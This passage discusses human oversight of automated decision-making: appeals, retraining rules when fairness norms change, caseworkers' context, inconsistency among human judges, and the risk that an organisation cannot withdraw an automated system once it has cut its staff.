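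Appeals can make better use of reviewers' time. In the example with 1,000 wrong decisions, suppose 400 of the people affected appeal, along with 600 people whose decisions were right. The reviewer now has 1,000 cases instead of 10,000 and can spend 50 minutes on each in the same 833 hours. If the extra time and the applicants' evidence help the reviewer correct half of the 400 wrong decisions, the reviewer will correct 200 errors instead of 100. But some people do not know how to appeal or do not have the time, and few appeal against a mistake in their favour.

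People also change their minds about what is fair. If an employer decides that career breaks should no longer count against applicants, a learned rule that penalises breaks will keep doing so until someone retrains or replaces it. Changing the rule and testing it again is more reliable than having reviewers correct the affected decisions one by one, because reviewers would have to catch every one.

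Case oversight is harder to replace when something happens that the records do not cover. The benefits office's model had no data on hospital stays, but a caseworker could call an applicant and learn why a form was late. A caseworker who sees only the score and the model's data cannot find out the reason, however long the review takes.

But reviews take time, so people wait longer for benefit payments. Some decisions leave no time for review. Kaya and Bogers mention collision detection, where people react too slowly to take part. People can still choose the goal of such a system, test its rule and withdraw it.

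People are also inconsistent. *Man and machine* describes large differences between judges in asylum cases, even when courts assign cases at random. In one experiment on bail, a rule that used only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5 percent of participants, although judges say they weigh many. In a study of sentencing in Virginia, judges who departed from an algorithm's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

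A model can reduce some of this variation even when it learns from the same people's decisions. In the bail study, a model trained to predict judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges, probably because it left out some of the noise in their choices. Such a model would not help an applicant whom every manager would reject for the same bad reason.

An organisation that automates most of its decisions may find it harder to withdraw the system. Green notes that people can lose skills when a machine takes over part of their work. A benefits agency that has dismissed its caseworkers cannot switch off a faulty model without delaying payments, unless it has kept enough trained staff or another tested rule to take over. Tesla's rolling-stop function was easier to withdraw because the cars could come to a full stop instead.
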